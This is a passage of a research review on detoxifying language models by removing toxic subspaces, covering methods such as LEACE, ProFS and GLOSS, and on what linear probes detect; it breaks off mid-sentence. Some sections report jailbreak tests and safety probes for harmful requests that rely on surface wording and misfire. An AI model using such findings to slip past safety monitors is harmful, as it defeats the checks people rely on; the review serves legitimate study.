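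The test sentences were easy, however. Wang and colleagues kept toxic sentences only if a classifier rated them above 0.8. The examples they took from Civil Comments were either comments that more than three-quarters of raters had called toxic or comments that no rater had. This selection leaves out most of the posts that divide raters and many insults that contain no insulting words. BERT also never saw a parent post. The results therefore provide little evidence about cases where word-based and context-based views of toxicity differ.

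Wang and colleagues also wanted to preserve the sentences' meaning, so they measured the cosine similarity between each sentence's vector before and after removing the subspace. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the transfer tests, the average similarity was between 0.68 and 0.81, which they call a small enough change. For projection removal, the cosine is the vector's new length divided by its old one, so a value of 0.7 means that the vector lost about half of its squared length. Blanking out the offensive words left an average similarity between 0.94 and 0.97. Removing the subspace changed the vectors far more than removing the insults did, so it probably took out much besides toxicity.

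### How a boundary can move

Wang and colleagues also removed the components one at a time from the Wikipedia vectors. Before any removal, the classifier labeled 1,001 of the 2,000 sentences toxic. Without the fifth component, it labeled 1,978 of them toxic, although the removal had barely changed the vectors (average cosine similarity 0.983). The classifier probably no longer worked properly on the altered vectors, since subtracting a component would not make harmless comments toxic. The same fault could explain why it labeled almost every sentence nontoxic after the full removal.

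A small example shows how this can happen. Give every sentence two coordinates, x and y. Let x be 5 for all sentences, and let y be +1 for toxic ones and −1 for harmless ones. Two classifiers that call a sentence toxic when the score is above zero could be

score A = x + y − 5

score B = −x + y + 5

Both scores equal y as long as x is 5, so both classifiers are always right. Suppose x is removed by setting it to 0. Score A becomes −4 for toxic sentences and −6 for harmless ones, so classifier A labels everything nontoxic. Score B becomes 6 and 4, so classifier B labels everything toxic. But y, which holds all the information about toxicity, has not changed, so a new classifier trained on the altered vectors would always be right.

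The same thing can happen to any linear classifier when sentence vectors share a large component along the removed direction. Training sets the classifier's fixed term to offset that component, and the term doesn't change when the component is removed. Whether every sentence then looks toxic or nontoxic depends on the sign of the classifier's weight along that direction, not on how much toxicity is left.

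The results for individual components fit this explanation. The size of the effect from removing a component evidently doesn't match how much of the difference between toxic and masked sentences it captures. Removing the fourth component cut the number of flagged sentences from 1,001 to 183, while removing the fifth raised it to 1,978, even though the two captured almost equal amounts of the difference, with singular values (a measure of spread) of 13.4 and 13.2. The first component captured far more, with a singular value of 64.8, but removing it left 217 flagged sentences, slightly more than removing the fourth.

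A shifted boundary would also explain the transfer between corpora. BERT's vectors for English sentences probably have a similar shared component whether the sentences come from Wikipedia or a news site, so removing it would disrupt all three classifiers similarly.

The first component of the subspace probably does contain some toxicity, because toxic and masked sentences differ so much along it. But the experiment can't distinguish the loss of information from the shift. Retraining the final layer on the altered vectors would have easily distinguished them. If the retrained classifier also scored about 0.5 on new sentences, that would be good evidence that linear classifiers, at least, could no longer detect toxicity. In a later thesis, *Sentence Level Embedding Detoxification via Toxic Component Removal*, Wang (2022) claims more cautiously that removal reduces the number of toxic representations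 and that encoders "can be reasonably detoxified".

### Recovering what was removed

Retraining had already exposed a weakness in gender debiasing. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. They took the 5,000 supposedly neutral words that had leaned most strongly male or female before debiasing, and trained a new classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which way each had leaned. It was right for 88.9% of the other 4,000 words, compared with 98.3% using the original vectors.

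After projection removal, Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters by vector similarity, without using labels. The clusters matched the original division into male and female with 92.5% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Projection removal changes how words relate to the gender direction but leaves most of their relations to each other unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction measures a word's gender association well but does not determine it.

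Toxicity could survive in the same way, since insults share more than their position along one line. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, tested this on a recent language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used activation addition, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors instead of projecting anything out. A toxicity classifier trained beforehand labeled 99.4% of the treated toxic vectors nontoxic, compared with 14.6% of the untreated ones. By Wang and colleagues' standard, this is close to perfect removal.

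New classifiers trained on the treated vectors identified the toxic ones with 100% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on untreated vectors and 50% for guessing, so the treatment had made toxicity easier to detect. Shifting every vector equally could not do that, so the method presumably moved vectors differently depending on their original label, which gave the new classifiers an extra clue. The result shows that a reused classifier can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show that Wang and colleagues' vectors would behave the same way, because projection removal is a different operation.

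### What INLP and LEACE guarantee

Later erasure methods retrain the classifier as part of the procedure. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats both steps on what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

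After 35 rounds of INLP on static word vectors, the accuracy of a linear gender classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions derived from hand-picked pairs such as "he" and "she" left it at 80.7%. Hand-picked pairs therefore miss much of what a classifier can use even for gender, where good pairs exist, and they will probably work less well for toxicity, where the pairs are worse. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered gender from the treated vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because INLP is designed only to defeat linear classifiers.

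INLP can remove many directions. For BERT's vectors of short biographies, the researchers trained 300 classifiers one after another to remove gender, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They concluded that dozens or hundreds of directions encode gender. That number depends heavily on the method. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the average male and the average female vector, protected word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed them less.

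*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction can be enough. It proves that a linear classifier trained in the usual way does no better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same average vector. The proof that equal averages suffice is short. A linear classifier's score for a class's average vector is the average of its scores for the members of that class. Standard training losses are convex, so replacing each member's score with the class average can't increase the average loss. If the two classes have the same average vector, this replacement gives every input the same score, so a constant score does at least as well as the classifier.

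The method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It applies

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the unwanted property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Because the formula subtracts μ first, it removes only a vector's deviation from the average, leaving the average unchanged. In the example with x and y, every sentence has the average value of x, so removing deviations along x would change nothing and both classifiers would keep working. Subtracting the average first would also have prevented the shift that may have affected Wang and colleagues' results.

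*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser. The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers. If half the toxic sentences lie at +1 on some line, the other half at −1, and the harmless ones at 0, both groups average 0, but a classifier that measures distance from zero can still separate them.

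LEACE also works on the data as a whole, not on groups within it, which matters a great deal if toxicity depends on context. Suppose one coordinate measures how coarse a comment is, with +1 for coarse and −1 for polite. On a bereavement forum, the toxic comments are coarse and the harmless ones polite. On a boxing forum, the harmless comments are coarse banter and the toxic ones are polite insinuations. If all four kinds of comment are equally common, toxic and harmless comments both average 0, so LEACE leaves this coordinate unchanged. Yet anyone who knows which forum a comment comes from can tell from this coordinate whether it is toxic.

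In medical images, He and colleagues found this kind of leak. After LEACE had removed the information about whether a patient had a chest tube, classifiers could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. They also prove that when the property to be erased is associated with a property worth keeping, any method that hides the first from linear classifiers both overall and within each group destroys the linear signal for the second. Toxicity probably has this problem with topic, because topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy in the prompts that Simai and colleagues used. A version of LEACE that He and colleagues offer equalises the averages within each group, but it needs labelled groups, and nobody has a complete list of the contexts that affect toxicity.

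Reusing a classifier trained before erasure can mislead even when the erasure is sound. In the LEACE experiments with biographies, erasing gender reduced the gap between how well a profession classifier recognised men's and women's jobs from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the altered vectors raised the gap to 0.158.

However, information that can be recovered from a model's internal vectors may not show up in its behaviour. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, to prefer less toxic replies, and the share of toxic replies to hostile comments fell from 23% to between 11% and 15%. New linear probes could still detect toxicity in the model's vectors, with scores between 0.77 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment was small, with one training run per method and 100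 test prompts, but it suggests that a model can write less toxic text while still representing toxicity. Wang and colleagues left text generation out of their tests to avoid confusing the effect of the subspace with that of the step that turns vectors into words. Their results therefore do not show whether removing a toxic subspace would make a model's writing less toxic.

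## The case for one toxic subspace in current language models

Since 2024, researchers have run the test that Wang and colleagues left out. They remove a toxic direction or subspace from a language model, have the model generate text, and score the text with a separate classifier. The classifier's only input is that text, so the scores can't be an artefact of a classifier boundary that shifted when the vectors changed.

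A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector that it updates through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of this vector with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the largest products are the most likely to come next.

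The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming vector and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The "key" vectors kᵢ and the "value" vectors vᵢ are fixed parts of the model, and only the amounts mᵢ depend on the input. If toxicity has a fixed location in the model, the value vectors are a sensible place to look for it.

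### Toxic vectors

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for toxicity in the value vectors of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and 4,096 value vectors in each, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a linear probe on Jigsaw's labelled comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked out the value vectors closest in direction to the probe. To see which tokens each vector makes more likely, they listed those whose output vectors had the largest dot products with it. For one vector in layer 19, these are swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". For another, in layer 12, they include "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

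The researchers tested these vectors on the "challenge" set of Real Toxicity Prompts, 1,199 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction after the last layer lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting the layer-19 vector alone lowered it to 0.305. Both changes raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. The unaltered model completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity, while the altered one completed it with "work".

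Lee and colleagues also trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. This lowered the score further, to 0.208, but left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the model had made them less active. When they multiplied just seven of the matching key vectors by ten, the score went back up to 0.458. If training only bypasses the toxic vectors, removing them looks like a more secure solution.

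### One subspace per layer

In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) remove a subspace from the value vectors themselves. Their method, ProFS, needs pairs of toxic and nontoxic text, and they used 500 of the pairs Lee and colleagues had made for DPO. Each pair came from GPT-2 continuing the same Wikipedia sentence twice, once normally and once with the toxicity probe guiding it towards toxic text.

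In each of the later layers, ProFS subtracts the nontoxic text's vector from the toxic one's. It removes from these differences the component along the average nontoxic vector, which mostly reflects common words such as "the" and "and". Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, then finds the directions v₁ to v_k along which the differences are largest. ProFS keeps two of them in GPT-2 and ten in larger models, and edits the matrix W of value vectors:

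W' = (I − P)W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ

This applies projection removal once to every value vector in the layer. The block's output is a sum of those vectors, so it also loses its component in the subspace, whatever the input. The edited model runs as fast as before.

In GPT-2 Medium, editing lowered the average Detoxify score from 0.480 to 0.268 and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered the score only to 0.364. This comparison makes editing look somewhat better than it should, since Lee and colleagues trained with about 6,000 pairs and got a much larger reduction from DPO, though they measured toxicity with Perspective.

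A toxicity score means little without a measure of damage to the model, because gibberish is seldom toxic. In one control, Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words. Toxicity fell to 0.099, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model repeatedly wrote strings such as "c0".

Swapping the toxic and nontoxic labels in half of the pairs made almost no difference to ProFS because, as in Wang and colleagues' work, a reversed difference counts the same as the original. Uppaal and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people often disagree about which text is toxic. But it also means that ProFS finds whatever differs most within the pairs, whether or not that difference is toxicity. In the samples they print, the nontoxic texts read like an encyclopedia or a news report, while the "toxic" ones are slangy and not always offensive. One praises "a very good episode". In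 GPT-2, the first two directions correspond to swear words, but the third corresponds to words such as "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth to words such as "globalization" and "empire".

### From layers to one global subspace

The strongest current case for a fixed subspace comes from GLOSS (global toxic subspace suppression). *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) first described the method, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) revised it and tested it on newer models.

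They first deleted the 500 most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, by setting their amounts mᵢ to zero. The average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

One reason is that the amount mᵢ can be negative, which reverses the value vector's effect. One of Qwen3's "nontoxic" vectors promotes "heed" and "stable" when its amount is positive, and swear words when it is negative. When Duan and colleagues set the signs of the amounts so that every value vector's contribution pointed away from the toxic direction, Qwen3's toxicity score dropped to nearly zero.

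Another reason is that the remaining vectors can combine to replace a missing one. Suppose the toxic direction is (0, 1) and someone deletes the value vector (0, 1). If the value vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) remain, the block can still produce (0, 1) by subtracting the second from the first. Removing the toxic direction from all the value vectors would prevent this.

The deletion experiment removed only 500 of the 98,304 vectors in GPT-2 Medium, or about 0.5%. Some of the others probably also point partly in the toxic direction, so the result doesn't prove that harmless vectors rebuilt the toxicity. It is still a good reason to remove directions rather than individual vectors. Subtracting a single direction worked much better for Lee and colleagues, presumably because it acts on the sum of the vectors, whichever ones contributed.

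Duan and colleagues also objected to finding a separate subspace in each layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, the main direction from layers 21 and 22 corresponds to swear words, but layer 27's corresponds to "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". They conclude that some layers represent toxicity too weakly for 500 pairs to reveal it. These formal words may also be one end of a line with slang at the other, because singular value decomposition doesn't determine which end is positive.

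GLOSS therefore pools the candidates from all layers, in four steps:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and nontoxic sentences through the model. In each layer, find the directions along which the feed-forward outputs differ most within pairs, much as in ProFS.
2. List the tokens that each direction favours most, and score the direction by the share of them that are on a list of bad words. If nine of a direction's top 20 tokens are on the list, it scores 0.45.
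3. Keep the directions from any layer that score above τ = μ + ασ, where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and α sets how strict the selection is. Merge them with principal component analysis, keeping enough components to explain 75% or 80% of their variation.
4. Project this one subspace out of the value vectors in a chosen range of layers, using the same formula as ProFS.

For example, if the average score is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.1 and α = 2, a direction needs a score above 0.25. As published, the second step counts tokens at only one end of each direction, so it could miss a direction whose swear words lie at the other end, unless the software checks both.

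The toxic subspace is very small. It has eight dimensions in Qwen3-8B, where vectors have 4,096 entries, and between five and 14 across the six models in the 2026 paper.

### Whether the layers share a subspace

A shared subspace is plausible because every block adds its output to the same running vector, so all layers use the same coordinates. Duan and colleagues found that the main toxic directions in some neighbouring layers, such as layers 20 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B, are almost parallel. Other layers gave clearly different directions, so the team uses a subspace with several dimensions.

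They also took the direction d from layer 20, added 100 times d to the average vector x in the first and last layers, and found that the favoured tokens changed to swear words. They call this strong evidence of sharing, but it may be little more than arithmetic. If E is the matrix of output vectors, then

E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed

The second term is the same in every layer. Since Ed gives swear words high scores, making this term 100 times larger will rank them highest in almost any layer, unless x is very large. The test therefore doesn't show that the first layer itself uses d to represent toxicity. The text the edited model generates is better evidence.

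### What the edit achieves

Duan and colleagues gave six models the 1,199 challenge prompts and scored the first ten tokens of each continuation with Detoxify. These are the average scores:

| Model | Unedited | ProFS | GLOSS | Random subspace removed | Self-examination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.473 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.462 | 0.243 |
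| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.473 | 0.242 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 0.248 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.414 | 0.276 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.458 | 0.304 |

GLOSS cut toxicity scores by 38–54%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 5–18%, for example from 10.60 to 11.38 in Qwen3-8B. On a second set of about 1,500 longer English prompts, Qwen3-8B's toxicity score fell from 0.614 to 0.134. Scores also stayed low in three Qwen3 models under two automated jailbreak methods, which search for prompts that provoke harmful output.

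The random-subspace control is the best evidence that the directions matter. Duan and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, all orthogonal to the toxic subspace, and toxicity hardly changed. The reduction from removing the toxic directions is therefore not a general effect of damaging the model. Oddly, removing eight random directions raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity to 13.83, more than removing the toxic ones did, and the paper doesn't explain why.

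A second control supports the ranking step. Merging the candidate directions without ranking them reduced Qwen3-8B's toxicity only to 0.298 and raised its perplexity to 15.24. Some of the largest differences within the pairs evidently have more to do with the model's general ability to write than with toxicity.

The number of pairs also matters. With 50 pairs, GLOSS lowered Qwen3-8B's score only to 0.428. The score fell to 0.326 with 200 pairs and 0.253 with 500, and hardly improved after that. ProFS needed fewer pairs in GPT-2, where 50 made a clear difference.

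The evidence that one global subspace is better than one per layer is weaker. GLOSS had lower toxicity and perplexity than ProFS in all six models, but the toxicity scores were nearly equal in Gemma-2-9B (0.228 against 0.231) and close in Qwen3-14B. The methods also edited different layers in most models. In Qwen3-14B, for instance, GLOSS edited layers 16 to 48 and ProFS only layers 25 to 48. Llama-3.1-8B is a fairer comparison because both methods edited the same layers, and GLOSS had a clear advantage there.

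The last column shows results for self-examination, which doesn't edit the model. The model rates its own output for harm, tries again up to three times if the rating is too high, and gives no answer if every attempt fails. With Qwen3-8B, judging the finished text this way worked about as well as removing a subspace. It scored 0.243, slightly better than GLOSS, and left perplexity almost unchanged at 10.62. GLOSS did better on these prompts in the other five models. Self-examination also takes extra computation every time, and it can lower the score by refusing, which perplexity on Wikipedia text doesn't measure.

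Duan and colleagues also list the tokens that the removed directions favour, as evidence that they removed the right thing. In Qwen3-8B, these are mostly swear words. In GPT-J, the second direction favours "males", "Females" and "Sex", so removing it might also affect harmless text about men and women.

The lists for two of the other models are unreliable. The lists printed for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in 2026 are identical to the ones Duan and colleagues printed for OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B in 2025. Models with different vocabularies are very unlikely to produce the same lists, so at least one version probably contains a copying error.

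### A subspace from gradients

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to find the subspace in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (This is a different Singh from the one who co-wrote *Representation Surgery*.) They object that earlier methods often rely on toxicity labels that depend on single words, although toxic meaning may emerge only from a whole passage. They also object that a direction that separates toxic from nontoxic text may not be the one that makes a model write toxic text. They argue that gradients are better suited to finding the cause, because a gradient measures how a small change in a vector would change the model's output.

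They had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored each continuation as a whole with a toxicity classifier. They then masked one token at a time and scored the continuation again. A token counts as toxic if

s(y) − s(y without the token) ≥ 0.5

where s(y) is the score of the full continuation. For each toxic token, they took the model's final vector h just before it wrote the token, and calculated the gradient of the token's log-probability:

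g = ∇ₕ log p(token | h)

They scaled the gradients to length 1, applied singular value decomposition to them, and kept the top 1,024 directions as the toxic subspace. While the model writes, the method reduces the part of every final vector that lies in this subspace:

h' = h − βPh

If β is 1, this is ordinary projection removal. Singh and colleagues used smaller values, such as 0.5 for Mistral-7B, so their method weakens the subspace without removing it.

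The gradient has a simple form. The model computes probabilities from the dot products of h with the output vectors w, so

g = w_token − Σ pⱼwⱼ

The sum is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose that after "she's full of" the model gives "crap" a probability of 0.5, "it" 0.3 and "herself" 0.2. The gradient for "crap" is then 0.5w_crap − 0.3w_it − 0.2w_herself, which points towards "crap" and away from the alternatives.

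The gradient identifies a cause only in the narrow sense that it shows what would make the model more likely to write "crap". The same formula would work just as well for "herself", because information about toxicity enters only through the choice of tokens. The method therefore still depends on word-level labels. Singh and colleagues begin by scoring whole continuations, but they keep only the vectors of tokens marked as toxic.

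The masking test also excludes many kinds of toxic text. "Go back to where you came from" has no single word whose removal would obviously make it harmless, so it would probably contribute nothing. Even a continuation with two obscenities might contribute nothing, because masking either one leaves the other and the score may stay high. The exact threshold matters little, since varying it between 0.3 and 0.8 changed the final toxicity score by at most 0.003, but no threshold helps when the insult depends on several words together.

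The results are nonetheless good for the larger models. These are average Detoxify scores for continuations of 20 tokens, on the same challenge prompts:

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.504 | 0.314 | 7.71 | 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 0.393 | 0.259 | 8.96 | 12.18 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.509 | 0.362 | 13.35 | 15.31 |
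| GPT-2 Medium | 0.543 | 0.539 | 30.01 | 30.16 |

Accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge barely changed, and Mistral-7B took about 3% longer to generate each token. By Singh and colleagues' own figures, perplexity rose by 19% in Mistral-7B and by 36% in Mistral-7B-SFT, a version with further training on example answers, although they say in their conclusion that it did not increase.

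In Mistral-7B, the gradient method did slightly better than ProFS, which scored 0.348, and using both together lowered the score to 0.297. This suggests that the gradient method can reduce some of the toxicity ProFS leaves behind, though part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention.

The failure in GPT-2 Medium may have a simpler cause than the model's small size, which is Singh and colleagues' explanation. The model's vectors have only 1,024 entries, so the 1,024 orthogonal directions of the "toxic subspace" span the entire space. With β = 0.1, the formula then becomes h' = 0.9h, which shrinks the vector without turning it and so leaves the ranking of the next tokens unchanged.

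A subspace of 1,024 directions is a quarter of the space in Mistral-7B and GPT-J, so it must contain a great deal besides toxicity. GLOSS removed only five directions from GPT-J and, in the 2025 version, 45 from Mistral-7B. When Singh and colleagues completely removed the 1,024-direction subspace from Mistral-7B's final vectors, toxicity fell to 0.078 but perplexity rose to 94. They didn't try weakening a random subspace of the same size, so nobody knows how much of the improvement depends on the gradients.

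The method worked better when it intervened only if a classifier predicted that the next token would be toxic. Mistral-7B's toxicity score fell to 0.286 and its perplexity was 8.58, both lower than when the method altered every vector. The subspace was still fixed, but whether the method used it depended on the text.

### What ten or twenty tokens can show

These experiments are good evidence that a fixed edit can lower measured toxicity in a language model with modest side effects. Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS on six models with two sets of prompts and compared it with a random control. But the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the results extend to larger ones.

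It is less clear what kind of toxicity has gone down. GLOSS uses a list of bad words to choose its directions, and the final scores come from Detoxify, which also seems to rely heavily on individual words. Removing directions that favour swear words should lower the Detoxify score even if the model is just as hostile in polite language. Duan and colleagues say that another signal, such as a classifier's score, could replace the list, but they report no test of this.

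One of their own examples illustrates the problem. Given the prompt "Get your head out of your... let's be polite here", the unedited Qwen3-14B continued with "your ass", which scored 0.855. After the edit, it continued with "your posterior and get to work!", which scored 0.011. The second continuation is more polite, as the prompt requested, but it makes the same rebuke.

The continuations are also only ten tokens long, which is enough for an obscenity but often too short for an insinuation that builds over several sentences or a quotation that the writer then rejects. The challenge prompts are designed to provoke toxic text, so the reductions don't show how much difference the edit would make in ordinary use.

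The tests for side effects have a similar gap. They use Wikipedia articles and reasoning questions, which contain little swearing or quarrelling, so they would not show whether an edited model had become worse at writing a novel's dialogue, translating an insult or quoting abuse in order to report it. Both methods make the same words less likely in all of these cases. Neither paper tests whether a new classifier could still recover toxicity from the altered vectors, or whether the models behave differently when the context makes the same words harmless or cruel.

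## Whether toxic directions track words or meaning

Defenders of toxic subspaces can reply that a fixed direction can still be sensitive to context, because a contextual model's vector for a word depends on the surrounding text. When "Keep the hell out" follows the question about a film title, the vector for "hell" may be quite different from its vector in a command, so the same direction could be used to classify the first use as harmless and the second as toxic.

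This is a good reply, provided that the model receives the question. Pointing out that the direction never changes is therefore not enough to refute the subspace view. The dispute is about what information a given direction captures from the vectors. GLOSS ranks its directions with a list of bad words, and Singh and colleagues label one token at a time, so both methods favour vocabulary from the start. A probe trained on people's judgements of whole comments could in principle find something closer to meaning.

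### Praise, insult and irony

Some kinds of toxicity are out of reach for a fixed direction unless the model has already done part of the work. Suppose that a layer stores two facts about a remark. The number w is +1 if the words are praise and −1 if they are an insult, and t is +1 if the tone is sincere and −1 if it is ironic. To keep the example simple, count sincere insults and ironic praise as toxic, and sincere praise and ironic insults (such as "you absolute idiot" between friends) as harmless:

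| | Sincere (t = +1) | Ironic (t = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise (w = +1) | harmless | toxic |
| Insult (w = −1) | toxic | harmless |

A linear score has the form aw + bt + c. Adding up the scores of the two toxic cases, and then those of the two harmless cases, gives

toxic: (a − b + c) + (−a + b + c) = 2c

harmless: (a + b + c) + (−a − b + c) = 2c

If both toxic cases scored above a threshold and both harmless ones below it, the toxic scores would have a larger sum than the harmless scores. The two sums are always equal, so no choice of a, b and c separates the toxic cases from the harmless ones.

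The model can solve the problem by combining the two facts. The quantity max(0, w − t) + max(0, t − w) is 2 for both toxic cases and 0 for both harmless ones, and a feed-forward block can compute something like it because the block is nonlinear. If a later layer stores the result, a single direction in that layer can separate the toxic cases from the harmless ones.

Lee and Kondor (2026) ran an artificial version of this test in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They hid two features, each either +1 or −1, in 64-entry vectors and trained probes to tell whether the features were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply entries together, was always right.

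If the model in this example stored only w and t, projecting out both directions would hide the toxicity, but the model could then no longer distinguish praise from insults or sincerity from irony.

A similar problem arises when software checks whether a text breaks a written rule. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone determines the answer. All the fast detectors they tested failed, including one of their own that used a fixed direction, while step-by-step reasoning succeeded. One detector could locate the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

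The result concerns data-protection violations rather than toxic language, but moderators face the same kind of problem when one forum allows banter that another bans. It suggests that a detector has to combine the context with the text it is judging, not just have the context in its input.

### How far word counts go

To test whether a direction tracks more than words, researchers can compare it with a classifier that only counts words. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

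Lee and Kondor trained a classifier on counts of single words and adjacent word pairs, giving less weight to words that occur in many texts. The pairs were its only information about word order. They compared it with a linear probe that they trained on one Qwen model and transferred to a smaller one without using labels from the smaller model. For toxicity they used ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot, so some of the "toxic" examples may be improper requests rather than insults. They also tested detecting jailbreak prompts and positive or negative sentiment.

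| Task | Test texts | Word counts | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | all | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| Toxicity | without the 50 most telling words | 0.751 | 0.969 |
| Toxicity | similar vocabulary in both classes | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaks | all | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| Jailbreaks | similar vocabulary in both classes | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Sentiment | all | 0.845 | 0.966 |
| Sentiment | without the 50 most telling words | 0.702 | 0.944 |

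Word counts predict the labels in the ordinary test sets so well that a probe's high score there is weak evidence of whether the probe detects words or meaning. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 most predictive words, so removing all texts with those words left no jailbreaks to detect.

The harder toxicity tests favour the probe. It did no worse when the 50 telling words were removed, so it can't have depended on those words alone. But the researchers chose words that the word counter relied on, so removing them was bound to hurt the word counter most. A language model has also seen enough text to represent rare insults much like common ones. A probe could therefore recognise an insult that never appeared in its training examples and still be judging one word at a time. The test shows at least that the probe recognises more toxic words than the word counter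 does.

Other comparisons between directions and word counts have had mixed results. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a single direction on ten of eleven datasets and tested it on the eleventh, holding out each dataset in turn. The direction and word counts both had an average AUROC of 0.728, but their scores differed widely on some datasets. On one set of regulatory cases, the direction scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523, while on a set of legal questions, the direction scored 0.549 and word counts 0.865. On ToxicChat, the direction scored slightly higher, at 0.706 against 0.674. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier did clearly worse than a probe at recognising high-stakes conversations.

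### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Much of the best evidence on what probes detect concerns harmful requests, which differ from toxic language. "How do I make a bomb?" is a harmful request, for example, but it insults nobody. Researchers fit probes the same way for both, however, and alarming words can occur in harmless texts in both cases.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that such probes rely on surface features. The team trained probes to separate collections of malicious prompts from collections of ordinary instructions, and the probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections. A simple classifier based on word counts usually exceeded 95%. On malicious prompts from two other collections, the probes caught fewer than half, and in one case none.

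The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, the false positive rate fell to 17% or less. The probes had evidently learned the sentence structure typical of malicious prompts. They also flagged between 40% and 80% of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

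Training did little to make these probes learn anything better, because the malicious and harmless prompts came from different collections with different styles. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe counterpart is "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos left a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts out of each probe's training, then tested the probe on them.

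In four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which counted short runs of letters, reached 0.728. So the probes detected information that was not available from the vocabulary alone, at least when the deciding context was in the same sentence.

Tsatsos then tried the probes on prompts from other sources. The AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged these shares of the new prompts:

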